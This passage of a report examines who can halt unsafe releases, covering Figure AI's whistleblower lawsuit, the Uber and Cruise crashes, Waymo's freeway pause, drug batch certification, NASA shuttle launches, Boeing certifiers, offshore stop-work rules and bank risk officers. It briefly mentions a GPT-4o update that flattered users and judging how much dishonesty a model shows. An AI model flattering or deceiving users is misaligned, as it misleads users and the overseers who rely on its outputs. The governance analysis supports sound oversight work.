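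Figure also showed prospective investors a product safety plan. Gruendel alleges that the plan helped persuade them to invest and that Edelberg "gutted" it afterwards. He warned Figure's leaders that investors could see the change as fraudulent. The timing of the cuts isn't entirely clear. *‘Skull-Cracking Force’* places them after the funding round closed, while Landymore places them before the impact tests in July. *Engineer says he was fired after warning* (Ngo, 2025) dates the round that valued Figure at $39 billion to September, two months before the lawsuit. The investors may have committed their money some time before Figure announced the round.

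This allegation is potentially the most serious for Figure because it involves people outside the company. A chief executive can drop an internal safety plan whenever he likes, but dropping one that investors relied on is riskier. Gruendel may have gained some real authority when Figure showed investors his plan, but that authority would have helped him only if they found out about the cuts and cared about them. Figure may have had sound engineering reasons to change the plan. A court would need to know what the company had promised investors and what it told them later.

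### The dismissal, and Figure's answer

The day after the impact test, according to Gizmodo's account of the complaint, Figure's vice president of growth told Gruendel he was getting a $10,000-a-year raise. The accompanying note praised his "continued growth and impact at Figure". The same executive fired him about five weeks later, on 2 September. Gruendel says the company cited a "change in business direction" but actually fired him for his written complaints about the robots. He is suing for whistleblower retaliation and wrongful termination.

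A Figure spokesperson told CNBC that the company had dismissed Gruendel for "poor performance" and that his allegations were "falsehoods that Figure will thoroughly discredit in court".

The raise casts doubt on Figure's account, because companies don't usually reward an employee five weeks before firing him for poor work. The company's explanation also seems to have changed between September and November, though managers often give a vague reason to spare someone's feelings. But the raise also complicates Gruendel's account, because he had been voicing concerns since his first week and his bosses were apparently still happy to keep him in late July. If he is right, something must have changed in August. He can point to a series of written complaints about the safety cuts and the robots' behaviour, which would have been harder for the company to ignore than remarks in a meeting.

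Gruendel had also praised Figure's safety work in public. On 30 June 2025 he wrote on LinkedIn that Figure's approach "consistently prioritizes the highest risks" and that he believed it had designed the safest lithium-ion battery on the humanoid market. Figure's lawyers may well quote this post, but it was mainly about the battery, and a safe battery does not prevent a robot from striking things around it.

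More than a year after the dismissal, Modern Robotics' *Leader spotlight* (2026), a December profile of Adcock, still included the safety lawsuit. The published accounts of the case contain allegations and a denial but no court findings. The company's internal messages and impact-test data could settle much of the dispute by showing what Gruendel reported, who read it and what they did.

Figure unveiled a newer robot, the Figure 03, five weeks after dismissing Gruendel. It is lighter and has soft textiles and foam padding. Figure AI's *F.02 Decommission* (2026) announced that maintaining the company's F.02 robots no longer made sense, and described training them to jump into molten steel at a Finnish foundry. If Figure kept none of them, nobody will be able to repeat the impact tests on that model, though a court could still look at the records. The newer design may have fixed some of the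 problems, but the change of model doesn't show whether Figure treated Gruendel fairly.

### What authority did Gruendel have on paper?

Gizmodo, Landymore and *‘Skull-Cracking Force’* don't mention Gruendel having any power to block a release or withhold a required signature, although his title suggests that he had some control over whether a robot was safe enough to release. They describe him writing plans, which Adcock and Edelberg approved, and sending warnings, which the two executives could ignore. On this evidence, he was an adviser with access to the chief executive, though Figure's internal rules could show otherwise.

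His objections concerned three kinds of decision: whether to put robots in homes, which was still a plan when Figure dismissed him; whether employees could stand close to the F.02 while it was running; and whether engineers could remove a safety feature from the design. A veto over public launches would have helped him only with the first, and only once a launch was near. Getting employees away from the robot would have required stop-work authority, and keeping the safety feature would have required a rule that design changes needed his signature.

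If Gruendel's account is accurate, even a required signature might not have been enough. He alleges that Figure's vice president of commercial told him staff wouldn't follow his safety requirements because Adcock "would shoot us if we did it". Employees who expect the chief executive to side against the safety lead will probably ignore the lead's instructions, whatever the rules are. But if a signature had been required, Adcock or Edelberg would have had to sign in Gruendel's place, leaving a record of who accepted the risk.

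### Uber's test cars in Arizona

The events at Uber are much less in doubt because federal investigators have examined the company's safety failures. On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was behind the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, published its findings in November 2019.

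The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian because its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk. It classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a bicycle, and discarded its record of her movement each time the classification changed. It therefore could not calculate that she was walking into the car's path.

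The software detected that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking hard, because false alarms would otherwise make the car brake unnecessarily. At 40 mph, a car travels nearly 60 feet in that second. Uber had also disabled Volvo's built-in emergency braking for whenever Uber's own system was driving. That left the safety driver, Vasquez, to prevent the crash, and she had been looking at her phone.

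The NTSB found that Vasquez's failure to watch the road was the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's poor assessment of safety risks and weak supervision of its operators, and traced both to an inadequate safety culture. At the time of the crash, Uber's self-driving division had no formal safety plan, no separate safety department and no dedicated safety manager. The case therefore can't show whether a safety lead could have overruled the engineers.

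In autumn 2017, before the crash, Uber cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, with no safety manager to review the change. The NTSB concluded that this made the weak supervision worse, since a second person might have noticed that the first was looking at a phone. Uber had cameras inside the cars but rarely checked the recordings. Going from two operators to one is a smaller version of removing the safety driver, which Waymo treats as a release.

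### The email five days earlier

Robbie Miller, a manager in the division's testing operations group, had warned Uber's executives by email on 13 March, five days before the crash. He told Eric Meyhofer, the head of the division, and several other colleagues that a car had been damaged nearly every other day in February and that some operators didn't appear to have been properly vetted or trained. "We shouldn't be hitting things every 15,000 miles," he added. The Information, a technology news site, published the email's contents that December.

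Uber's record looks somewhat better in the NTSB's figures. The agency counted 37 crashes involving Uber's test cars in self-driving mode between September 2016 and March 2018, and in 33 of them another vehicle had hit the Uber car. Miller seems to have counted all damage, including scrapes and accidents caused by the operators. His count is a poor guide to how well the software drove, but it was good evidence that the operators weren't a reliable safeguard, the weakness that proved fatal in Tempe.

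Miller's email escalated his concerns to executives, and the tests could continue while they considered it. Five days is a short time for a large company to investigate a complaint, but Uber took only a day to suspend testing in every city after Herzberg's death. It could presumably have done so as quickly after the email if someone with the authority had found Miller's evidence convincing.

Uber's managers also had a commercial reason to keep the cars running. Later that March, The New York Times reported that Uber wanted to launch a driverless taxi service by the end of the year, and that staff were preparing for a visit from the new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi. Uber was struggling to meet its target of 13 miles between human interventions. An executive under pressure to improve that number quickly would have been reluctant to take cars off the road.

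In a more recent lawsuit, a manager dismissed by Tesla accuses the company of overextending the safety operators who oversee its robotaxis, according to *Fired Tesla manager says Full Self-Driving cars were 'rolling hazards'* (Campbell, 2026). This is an allegation, and the manager has an interest in the outcome. But Uber's crash shows why the operators' workload matters. A company may approve a car partly because operators can intervene, and that reason no longer holds if they later become too tired or distracted to do so.

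### Cruise and the woman under the car

At Cruise, a driverless-taxi company controlled by General Motors, many employees quickly learned what had gone wrong in a crash, but the cars stayed on the road.

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi braked but still hit her. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, and the taxi began to pull over, as Cruise had designed it to do after a minor collision. The woman was trapped underneath, and the taxi dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

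A human driver might well have hit her too, since she landed directly in front of the taxi, but the dragging was a fault in Cruise's system. Exponent, an engineering firm that analysed the crash, found that an attentive driver would have known there had been some kind of impact and would have checked before driving on. Every other Cruise taxi ran similar software, so any of them might have failed in the same way.

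Cruise nevertheless kept its driverless cars in service. On 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars, partly because it believed the company had misrepresented their safety. Two days later, Cruise paused driverless operations in the rest of the country. In November it recalled the software in 950 cars.

On the morning of 3 October, Cruise's staff knew that the software had just dragged someone along a street, and they couldn't have been confident about how rarely it would happen again. More than a month after the crash, Cruise published an estimate that, without a fix, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. If the fleet drove a million miles in the three weeks after the crash, the expected number of repeats would be between 0.01 and 0.1. An executive who had known this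 on 3 October could have decided that grounding hundreds of cars was an overreaction.

Cruise and General Motors hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate Cruise's dealings with the authorities. The firm's report, published in January 2024, found that more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators and city officials on 3 October. Cruise's representatives played a video of the crash in those meetings but didn't point out the dragging, and a poor internet connection kept some officials from seeing the video properly. The lawyers found no proof that Cruise had intended to deceive the regulators. They blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgement and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators.

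A safety lead at Cruise therefore wouldn't have needed to discover the fault. During those three weeks, the company had nobody who knew about it and was both able and willing to stop the cars. Regulators had that power but used it only after they learned the full story. Cruise delayed this, the only check that eventually worked, by failing to tell them about the dragging.

In November 2023 The Intercept reported on internal documents showing that Cruise's staff had already been worried about how its cars behaved around children. One assessment found that the cars might not drive more cautiously near them. Cruise responded that it was especially cautious about the risk to children and that the chance of a collision was very low. The documents show that staff could record a serious concern while the service kept running, but not that anyone asked for the cars to stop.

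Kyle Vogt, Cruise's chief executive and co-founder, resigned in November 2023, and the company dismissed nine senior figures the following month. In February 2024 it appointed Steve Kenner as its first chief safety officer. He reported to one of Cruise's two presidents, which kept him outside the engineering team. But outsiders never learned whether he could have stopped a launch against the presidents' wishes. General Motors ended its funding for the taxi service in December 2024, before Cruise resumed driverless rides for the public.

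### Waymo's freeway pauses

Waymo's pause in 2026 is a milder case, because the company reported no collisions or injuries. On 11 November, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had entered a stretch closed for construction, and one had tried to get round highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic (Fortune, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, 2026). Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year.

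The ban applied only in California, so the rest of the pause was Waymo's choice. This was sensible because a car that misinterprets a road closure in California could do the same in Arizona. Waymo also avoided stopping more than it needed to, and a week later its cars were still giving over half a million rides a week on city streets.

A safety lead can win a limited pause like this more easily than a full shutdown. To prevent another dragging, Cruise's staff would have had to ground every car or change how all of them responded to a collision, because the fault could occur on any street. Waymo could remove the risk by keeping its cars off one type of road. It lost some longer trips, but most of its customers could still get a taxi.

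By Waymo's own analysis, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes over more than 270 million driverless miles than comparable human drivers would have had. That average doesn't show that the cars can handle a closed freeway, because most of those crashes had nothing to do with construction sites, but an executive who wanted to keep the freeway service could still have cited it.

It isn't clear how senior the people who decided on the pause were, or whether anyone had argued for it before the ban. Waymo's on-call engineers could have taken the cars off freeways as soon as they learned of the problem. But because the pause was nationwide and followed a state order, it more likely came from senior management. If the engineers did restrict some cars earlier, that would be a good example of staff using their authority. Otherwise, they may have thought the incidents too minor or not felt free to suspend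 a popular service on their own.

### Could anyone below the chief executive have stopped the work?

| Company | Who had the power to stop, below the chief executive? | Did they use it? | What happened instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure AI, 2025 (alleged) | Not the head of product safety, judging by accounts of the complaint | No | Figure dismissed him |
| Uber, 2018 | No dedicated safety manager existed; an operator could stop one car | No | Uber suspended tests after the death |
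| Cruise, 2023 | Unclear | No | California suspended its permits, then Cruise paused elsewhere |
| Waymo, 2026 | On-call engineers, for cars already in service | Unknown | California banned freeway rides, then Waymo paused them elsewhere |

Waymo is the only one of the four companies where staff below the chief executive are known to have had the power to stop a whole fleet, but the public can't tell whether they used it in November. At Uber, Vasquez had the most immediate power to prevent harm. She could brake her own car but had no say in whether the company should be testing with a single operator.

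Uber and Cruise both grounded their cars within days when a death or a regulator forced them to, so practical difficulty had not kept them from stopping earlier. Before that, each company had only a warning or an uncertain estimate to weigh against the cost of grounding its cars. Safety leads usually have to argue from this kind of evidence, and somebody may already be hurt by the time the evidence is beyond dispute.

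A pause also changes the safety lead's position, because the lead no longer has to persuade someone to stop the cars and the company needs a decision to restart them. When Uber resumed testing in Pittsburgh in December 2018, it put two operators in each car and limited the speed to 25 mph. Its managers had chosen a single operator the year before, and after the crash they could no longer defend that choice. Waymo will have to make a similar decision about returning to freeways, and its Safety Board will have to approve the return if the company treats it as a significant expansion of where its cars drive.

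## How do older industries let one person refuse a release, and does it work?

In the European Union, a drug company can't sell a batch of medicine until a named specialist has certified it. Offshore oil workers in the United States can stop a job that puts someone in immediate danger. NASA's chief engineer and safety chief can refuse to endorse a launch, but the head of the agency can launch anyway, and did in 2006. Accident investigators often recommend powers like these. There is much less evidence on how many accidents these powers prevent, and some of the best evidence comes from banks.

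| Industry | Who can refuse | What they judge | Who can overrule them, or restart the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines, EU | A Qualified Person | Whether a batch matches the medicine's licence | Nobody without the same qualification |
| Medicines, US | The company's quality control unit | Whether a batch meets its specifications | Nobody named in the regulation |
| Spaceflight, NASA | The chief engineer and the safety chief | Whether a technical risk is acceptable | The Administrator, who heads the agency |
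| Airliners, US | Boeing employees acting for the regulator | Whether an aircraft meets safety rules | The regulator |
| Offshore drilling, US | Any worker | Whether someone is in imminent danger | The person with ultimate work authority |

### One signature for every batch of medicine

Even after regulators license a medicine, a factory can spoil a batch of it. Every European manufacturer must therefore name at least one Qualified Person, whose education and experience must meet legal requirements, according to *Will the EU Concept of the QP spread the World?* The European Commission's *Annex 16* (2015), the official guidance on this role, divides the release of a batch into three steps: staff check how the factory made and tested the batch, a Qualified Person certifies it, and the company moves it into saleable stock.

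Suppose a factory making 300,000 paracetamol tablets runs a mixer for ten minutes longer than the licence allows. The Qualified Person can still certify the batch if the tablets meet their registered specifications and an investigation finds that the effect on quality, safety and efficacy is negligible. This exception doesn't apply if the tablets contain too much paracetamol, so the sales director can argue for certification despite the mixing error, but not despite an excessive dose.

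Medicine tablets must stay at the factory, or travel under quarantine to another approved site, until someone certifies them. The company has to keep them out of saleable stock, for example by storing them separately or using a computer system that blocks their release. Microsoft seems to have had no such barrier when it tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India.

The Qualified Person can't watch every stage of production. Annex 16 lets them delegate 21 matters, including supplier audits, test results and investigations, to trained staff or outside firms. They must personally ensure only that the manufacturer's licence permits the certification, that the company has met any extra national requirements, and that the certification goes into a register. So although a Qualified Person has unusually strong formal authority, their authority in practice depends on whether the factory gives them accurate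 information.

The batch certificate carries the Qualified Person's name, and inspectors can ask to see the register for at least five years. Under the EU's medicines directive, national authorities can suspend a Qualified Person when they open proceedings against that person for failing to meet the role's obligations. Someone who signs for a bad batch to please a manager therefore risks their own career. But the manufacturer chooses and pays the Qualified Person, and may have several. Annex 16 does not forbid asking a second Qualified Person to certify a batch that the first has refused, though the second would take the same personal risk.

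In the United States, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Responsibilities of quality control unit* (2019) requires drug manufacturers to have a department, the quality control unit, with the authority to approve or reject ingredients, packaging, labels and finished drugs. The unit must also approve any specification that affects a drug's strength or purity, according to FindLaw's *Responsibilities of quality control unit*. A production manager therefore can't get a failed batch released by loosening the test.

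Companies sometimes bypass the quality unit. FDAnews reproduces an inspection finding that someone outside the unit had released a batch of lidocaine cream. The same person had approved the batch's manufacturing records, and the company's written procedures left out the unit's authority to reject batches. The inspectors could cite this as a violation because the regulation establishes whose approval counts. OpenAI's published rules don't require a safety lead's signature, so an outsider examining one of its launches couldn't cite the lack of one as a violation of those rules.

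Regulators decide whether paracetamol is safe enough for people to take when they license it. After that, the Qualified Person or the quality unit only checks that each batch matches what was licensed. An AI company could copy this check by having someone certify that the model on its servers is the version that passed the tests, with the same safeguards. That wouldn't have stopped the GPT-4o update that flattered users, because the update had done well in its tests.

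### How Challenger's engineers lost the argument

NASA's space shuttle programme also relied on signatures. Before each flight, contractors certified in writing that their parts were ready, and the approvals then passed up through several levels of NASA management. Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's solid-fuel booster rockets, certified Challenger's boosters on 9 January 1986.

On 27 January, the day before the launch, Thiokol's engineers learned that the temperature at the launch pad would fall to about 22°F (−6°C) overnight. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the sections of each booster, and the engineers expected them to seal more slowly in the cold. On the coldest launch so far, when the O-rings were at 53°F (12°C), hot gas had got past one of the seals. In a conference call that evening, Thiokol's head of engineering, Robert Lund, recommended waiting until the O-rings were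 at least 53°F.

Thiokol's objection was enough to stop the launch. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at NASA, was "appalled" by the recommendation but told the others on the call that he wouldn't launch against the contractor's advice. Challenger flew the next morning only because Thiokol changed its mind.

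Thiokol's team asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch until they felt nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, a senior vice president, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the final decision, and one of them, Joseph Kilminster, signed a recommendation to launch. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

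The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position to accommodate a major customer. Those managers, rather than the engineers who understood the O-rings best, controlled the required signature, so it protected the launch only as long as the managers could withstand the pressure.

NASA had also reversed the burden of proof. Lund told the commission that Thiokol normally had to show that its boosters were ready to fly, but that night he felt he had to prove they would fail. "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work," he said. When NASA asked Boisjoly to quantify his concerns, he had no data to do it with. Michigan Public (2026) reports that one of the engineers still believes, 40 years later, that nobody could have met NASA's demand. Safety leads at AI companies can face a similar demand when they have only impressions, as the testers of the GPT-4o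 update did.

The officials with the final say on launching Challenger never heard the engineers' argument against it. Stanley Reinartz, who managed NASA's shuttle projects office at the Marshall Space Flight Center, decided not to report it to them. The launch director, Gene Thomas, testified that he wouldn't have launched below 53°F if he had known about it. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project, had also waived a safety restriction on the boosters for six flights in a row without his superiors knowing. The Presidential Commission found that no safety official took part in the conference call where the engineers made their argument, because nobody had thought to invite one.

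### What the Columbia investigators wanted

After Challenger, NASA created a headquarters safety office but did not give its head direct authority over safety work across the agency. The safety staff still depended for much of their funding on the programmes they were supposed to check. On 1 February 2003, the shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing its crew of seven. The cause was a hole in its wing, made during launch by a piece of foam from the fuel tank.

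NASA told the Columbia Accident Investigation Board that any employee could stop an operation at the first sign of a problem. The board's *Report Volume I* (2003) concluded that this was not true in practice. Managers had come to see foam strikes as a maintenance problem, and safety staff had often accepted serious risks without the analysis to justify them.

A task force had suggested a stronger check the year before, in which NASA, the main contractor and an independent safety function would each hold a "key" to every launch. Any of them could have stopped a launch by withholding its key. The board didn't consider this perfect, but it agreed that an independent group should be able to halt preparations for a flight.

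The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended a technical authority funded directly by NASA headquarters, with no responsibility for schedules or costs. It alone would grant waivers from technical standards. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly and independently check whether each shuttle was ready. These powers would have mattered before Challenger, when Mulloy could waive the booster restriction himself and the programme's managers received no anomaly reports about damage to the O-rings because his project didn't class it as an anomaly.

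NASA now has separate technical authorities for engineering, safety and health. According to NASA's *Waiver FAQs*, a programme manager must either accept an authority's decisions on its own requirements or ask more senior officials to review them. A disagreement can rise level by level to the Administrator, who runs the agency. The technical authorities therefore hold a veto over the people responsible for the schedule, but not over the Administrator.

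### The no-go votes of 2006

This limit became clear before the July 2006 flight of the shuttle Discovery (STS-121), the second flight after the loss of Columbia. On the first, a year earlier, a one-pound piece of foam had broken off the fuel tank, and NASA had since removed the part it came from. Engineers then focused on the ice-frost ramps, the foam covering 37 metal fittings. They rated the danger "probable/catastrophic", meaning that over about 100 flights they would expect foam from the ramps to cause catastrophic damage. Harwood (2006) reported in *Officials tell reporters about 'no-go' shuttle launch votes* that no shuttle had flown before with a system formally rated an unacceptable risk.

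Wayne Hale, the shuttle programme manager, didn't think he alone could accept a risk rated that high, so he referred it to NASA's leaders. At the flight readiness review in June, the safety chief, Bryan O'Connor, and the chief engineer, Chris Scolese, both voted no-go. Everyone else on the review board voted to fly. O'Connor and Scolese still signed the certificate of readiness, but each added a handwritten note saying he was no-go but did not object to the flight.

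O'Connor thought the foam might damage Discovery too badly for it to return, but the crew could shelter on the space station until a rescue arrived. He considered the risk to the shuttle too high for the programme to accept, but not too high for the Administrator, Michael Griffin, to accept. He didn't appeal because the appeal would have gone to Griffin, who had attended the review and already accepted the risk.

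SpaceRef's *NASA STS-121 Post Flight Readiness Review Briefing (Transcript)* (2006) records Griffin telling reporters that the safety and engineering staff were obliged to tell him exactly what they thought, "but all of that is advice". As Administrator, he had to decide.

Griffin also disagreed with the engineers' rating. Shuttles had flown 114 times with these ramps, and foam from the ramps had never destroyed one. But by the calculation used earlier for Waymo's cars, 114 flights without such a loss are consistent with a risk of up to about 2.6% per flight. At that rate, the chance of losing a shuttle over the next 16 flights would be about one in three. The engineers could therefore have been right, though the true risk could also have been close to zero. Griffin's stronger argument was that NASA would fly only a few times before it had a better design. Over three flights, even a 2.6%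 risk per flight adds up to less than 8%.

Griffin also faced a deadline, because the shuttles were due to retire in 2010 and he wanted to finish the space station before then. He admitted that another major accident would probably end the programme, but he considered this a risk to the programme, not to the crew.

Discovery lifted off on 4 July and returned safely on 17 July. The safe return doesn't show that Griffin was right, because even with a 2.6% risk, about 97 flights in 100 would have returned safely. But he handled the override well. The objectors had put their case to him in person, their dissent was in writing, and he explained his reasons in public on the day the review ended. OpenAI has published no such record of dissent for GPT-6 Astra.

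NASA didn't keep up this standard. In June 2024 it launched two astronauts to the space station on the first crewed flight of Boeing's Starliner capsule, whose thrusters failed during the approach. Roberto (2026) quotes NASA's investigation, which found that leaders at Boeing and in NASA's own programme had signalled that they were ready to accept risk, and that this divided the team. SpaceQ reports that schedule pressure had again played a part. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026) quotes the current Administrator, Jared Isaacman, as saying that "programmatic advocacy exceeded reasonable bounds".

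NASA did refuse to let the astronauts return in the Starliner capsule. It brought the capsule back empty, and the astronauts waited more than eight months in total for another spacecraft to take them home. When NASA refused, everyone could see that the thrusters had failed, whereas the people who had doubts before the launch had to argue from less conclusive evidence.

### Boeing employees who work for the regulator

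A Boeing employee acting for the US government can refuse to approve an aircraft. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegates some of its certification work to selected Boeing staff, who check designs and aircraft against its safety rules. Boeing pays them, but in this work they represent the FAA, at least formally, including in disputes with Boeing's production managers.

In practice, certification staff often did not feel independent of their employer. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, a committee of the US House of Representatives investigated how the aircraft had won approval. It obtained an internal Boeing survey from 2016 in which 39% of the certification staff who replied had perceived undue pressure and 29% were worried about the consequences of reporting it.

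Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The Act makes it illegal for a supervisor at a maker of large airliners to interfere with the employees who do this certification work, and the FAA can fine the supervisor personally. Interference includes threats, harassment, and assigning certifiers duties that conflict with their certification work. Certifiers must report interference to a designated office in the company, which investigates and passes credible reports to the FAA. The FAA must also approve each person the company selects for the role.

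The Act helped, but it did not make the certifiers independent of their employer. An expert panel set up under the Act reported in February 2024 that Boeing's reorganisation of its certification unit had reduced opportunities for retaliation, but that managers could still retaliate, particularly through decisions about pay and furloughs. An employee may hesitate to ground an aircraft if the people who want it delivered can influence their pay.

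In September 2025 the FAA proposed fines of about $3.1 million against Boeing for hundreds of violations between September 2023 and February 2024. Most concerned quality control, but the FAA also alleged that a Boeing employee had pressured a certifier to sign off a 737 MAX so that Boeing could meet its delivery schedule. The certifier had already determined that the aircraft didn't comply with the standards. If the allegation is right, the certifier objected, as the system intended, and a colleague then tried to get the decision reversed despite the Act.

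The proposed fine is far less than the price of one 737 MAX, so it is unlikely to deter Boeing much. The FAA has a stronger sanction, which is to stop letting Boeing issue the final airworthiness certificates for its aircraft. It did this for the 737 MAX in 2019 and the 787 in 2022, and began to return some of this work to Boeing in September 2025. While the FAA's own inspectors issued the certificates, Boeing had less control over how fast it could deliver aircraft.

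### Any worker can stop an offshore job

On 20 April 2010 a blowout on the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico, killed 11 workers and caused a huge oil spill. The crew had the authority to stop work. Hours before the blowout, they tested whether the well was sealed and got abnormal pressure readings, but they accepted a mistaken explanation and carried on. A federal investigation listed the failure to stop work after several warnings among the contributing causes.

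In 2013 American regulators turned this authority from a company policy into a legal requirement. Offshore operators must let everyone on site stop work or refuse a task, without fear of reprisal, when there is an imminent risk of death, serious injury or significant environmental harm. Anyone told to stop must do so immediately. Operators must explain the authority to new workers and review it at every safety meeting.

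The same rules require operators to name one person with ultimate work authority over the whole operation, even when several rigs or vessels are working together. On the Deepwater Horizon, the captain and the rig's manager had been unsure which of them was in charge during the emergency. The person with ultimate work authority decides when the danger has passed and work can resume, and the operator must record that decision in writing.

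Stopping work on a rig is much easier than restarting it, because the most junior person can halt a job without writing anything, while a senior person must sign the decision to resume. Under a similar rule, any Figure employee who felt in danger from the F.02 robot could have stopped a test, and a manager would have had to justify restarting it.

Stop-work authority suits immediate dangers better than launches. A worker can see a colleague standing next to a faulty robot, but the harm from a chatbot may reach strangers months later. The Deepwater Horizon disaster also shows that people must recognise a danger before they can act on it, and may hold back even then. In a 2018 paper whose title begins "We can stop work, but then nothing gets done", David Weber and colleagues studied what helps workers stop unsafe work and what hinders them.

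A count of stopped jobs is hard to interpret. A rig where nobody stops work in a year might be very safe, or its crew might be afraid of their boss. A useful study would also have to count the times someone noticed a danger and kept quiet. The Boeing survey came closer to measuring this by asking employees about pressure and their fear of reporting it. But it covered only those who replied, and it didn't measure how many unsafe approvals followed.

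### Do independent checks reduce failures?

The Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit research centre, checks rockets for the US Air Force from the design stage onwards and writes a formal letter when it is satisfied that a rocket is ready. It has no responsibility for schedule or cost. The Columbia board reported a failure rate of 2.9% for launches with this check, compared with 14.6% in the commercial sector.

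The gap is large, but the independent check may account for only part of it. The Air Force may also have spent more on each launch or used more mature rockets than commercial companies. The board didn't attempt to compare similar rockets with and without the check, which would be needed to isolate its effect.

The board also admired the US Navy's nuclear reactor programme, which keeps safety decisions away from the managers responsible for costs and schedules. The Navy had run its reactors for more than 5,500 reactor-years without an accident. Statistically, this puts the true rate below about one accident per 1,800 reactor-years. The Navy also trains its crews intensively, encourages minority opinions and keeps the programme's director in post for at least eight years, so it's unclear from the safety record how much each practice helped.

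Researchers have had more data on banks, because there are many of them and they publish comparable accounts. A bank's chief risk officer has a job similar to a safety lead's, which is to object when traders or lenders want to take too much risk. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli scored more than 70 large American banking groups on the strength and independence of their risk management. The score reflected, among other things, whether the chief risk officer was a senior executive, how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's, and how active the board's risk committee was.

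Banks with higher scores before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans during it, less exposure to extreme losses, and share prices that held up better. Ellul and Yerramilli also found that, from 1995 to 2010, a higher score in one year went with a lower risk of extreme losses in the next. This makes it less likely that banks merely strengthened their risk teams after getting into trouble. But cautious directors might both hire a powerful risk officer and avoid risky loans, in which case the directors' caution could explain the lower losses.

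Vincent Aebi, Gabriele Sabato and Markus Schmid found in a 2012 study that, during the crisis of 2007 and 2008, banks whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board had significantly better share returns and returns on equity than banks whose officer reported to the chief executive or someone else. Most banks' shares were losing value, so a better share return usually meant a smaller loss. The usual signs of good governance, such as an independent board, were mostly unrelated to performance or associated with worse results.

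This is some of the most relevant evidence on where to place a safety lead in a company, but it has limits. The study measured shareholders' returns, not harm to the public, and it covered an unusual crisis. A board that wants to hear directly from its risk officer probably already takes risk more seriously. Neither study recorded whether a risk officer had ever vetoed anything, so the results concern an officer's standing in the bank more than the power to refuse.

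By contrast, a third study, which followed 157 large banks from 1995 to 2010, found that those that appointed a chief risk officer went on to hold more of the new, complex derivatives that the officers might have been expected to limit. *The Hazards of Expert Control* (2017), by Kim Pernell, Jiwook Jung and Frank Dobbin, offers as one explanation that traders policed themselves less once somebody else was responsible for risk. Some officers also saw their job as raising profits for shareholders.

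The three studies can all be right. A chief risk officer with high pay, a place among the top executives and direct access to the board may restrain a bank, while one with only the title may make everyone else feel safer. An AI company could have the same problem if its engineers test a model less carefully because the safety team will look at it later.

Product recalls are an ambiguous measure of whether quality officers are effective. A strong officer could reduce recalls by stopping faulty products before they leave the factory, or increase them by insisting that the company recall products it would rather leave on sale. A researcher would have to separate faults that the company found early from those it admitted only after someone got hurt.

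### What carries over to AI and robots?

A robot factory could adopt much of the medicine makers' system. Someone could test whether a sample of arms from each batch stops within a set distance, and keep the batch in the warehouse until the results are in. Software updates could go through the same check before they reach customers' homes. The difficulty is that the company would have to choose the stopping distance itself, because the standards for humanoid robots in homes are unfinished, whereas regulators approve the limits for a paracetamol tablet. Car-safety standards already include rules for keeping the person who checks the work independent of the team that did it.

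A new AI model is harder to check in this way because it often has no fixed specification. A Qualified Person compares a batch with a licence, whereas the person judging GPT-6.1 Astra had to decide how much dishonesty was too much. That decision is closer to the one Thiokol's engineers faced, when they had little data and the launch was outside the range of their experience. It leaves more room for disagreement, and for a manager to insist that the safety lead hasn't proved anything.

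NASA's practice in 2006 is more useful for such cases because it doesn't depend on a fixed pass mark. The engineers' rating determined how senior the person accepting the risk had to be, even though Griffin thought the rating was wrong. An AI company could rate a model's tendency to deceive in the same way, and leave the decision to the chief executive or the board when the rating is high.

The outside authority behind a refusal is the hardest part to copy. A Qualified Person answers to national medicines authorities, and a Boeing certifier answers to the FAA. No regulator has licensed or appointed Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, to refuse a launch on its behalf.

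Researchers would also struggle to repeat the bank studies with AI companies, because only a handful release the most advanced models, and they differ in almost everything else that might affect safety. If the company with the strongest safety lead had the fewest incidents, that could easily be a coincidence.

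## What does the law require, and can a government stop a launch?

None of the main American and European rules on AI models and household robots requires a company to appoint a safety lead who can refuse a release. They require documents, processes or a contact person, and mostly let the company choose who decides. A government can still stop a launch, or undo one. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department's restrictions led Anthropic to switch off two models three days after releasing them, and OpenAI limited the launch of a model at the government's request.

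| Rule | Applies from | Whom must the company name? | Can that person refuse a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 (AI models) | January 2026 | Nobody | Only if the company's own published rules allow it |
| New York's RAISE Act (AI models) | January 2027 | Three contacts for official questions | No |
| EU Code of Practice (AI models) | August 2025, for companies that sign | Executives who manage and monitor risk | The Code doesn't require it |
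| EU General Product Safety Regulation | December 2024 | A business in the EU that answers to the authorities | No |
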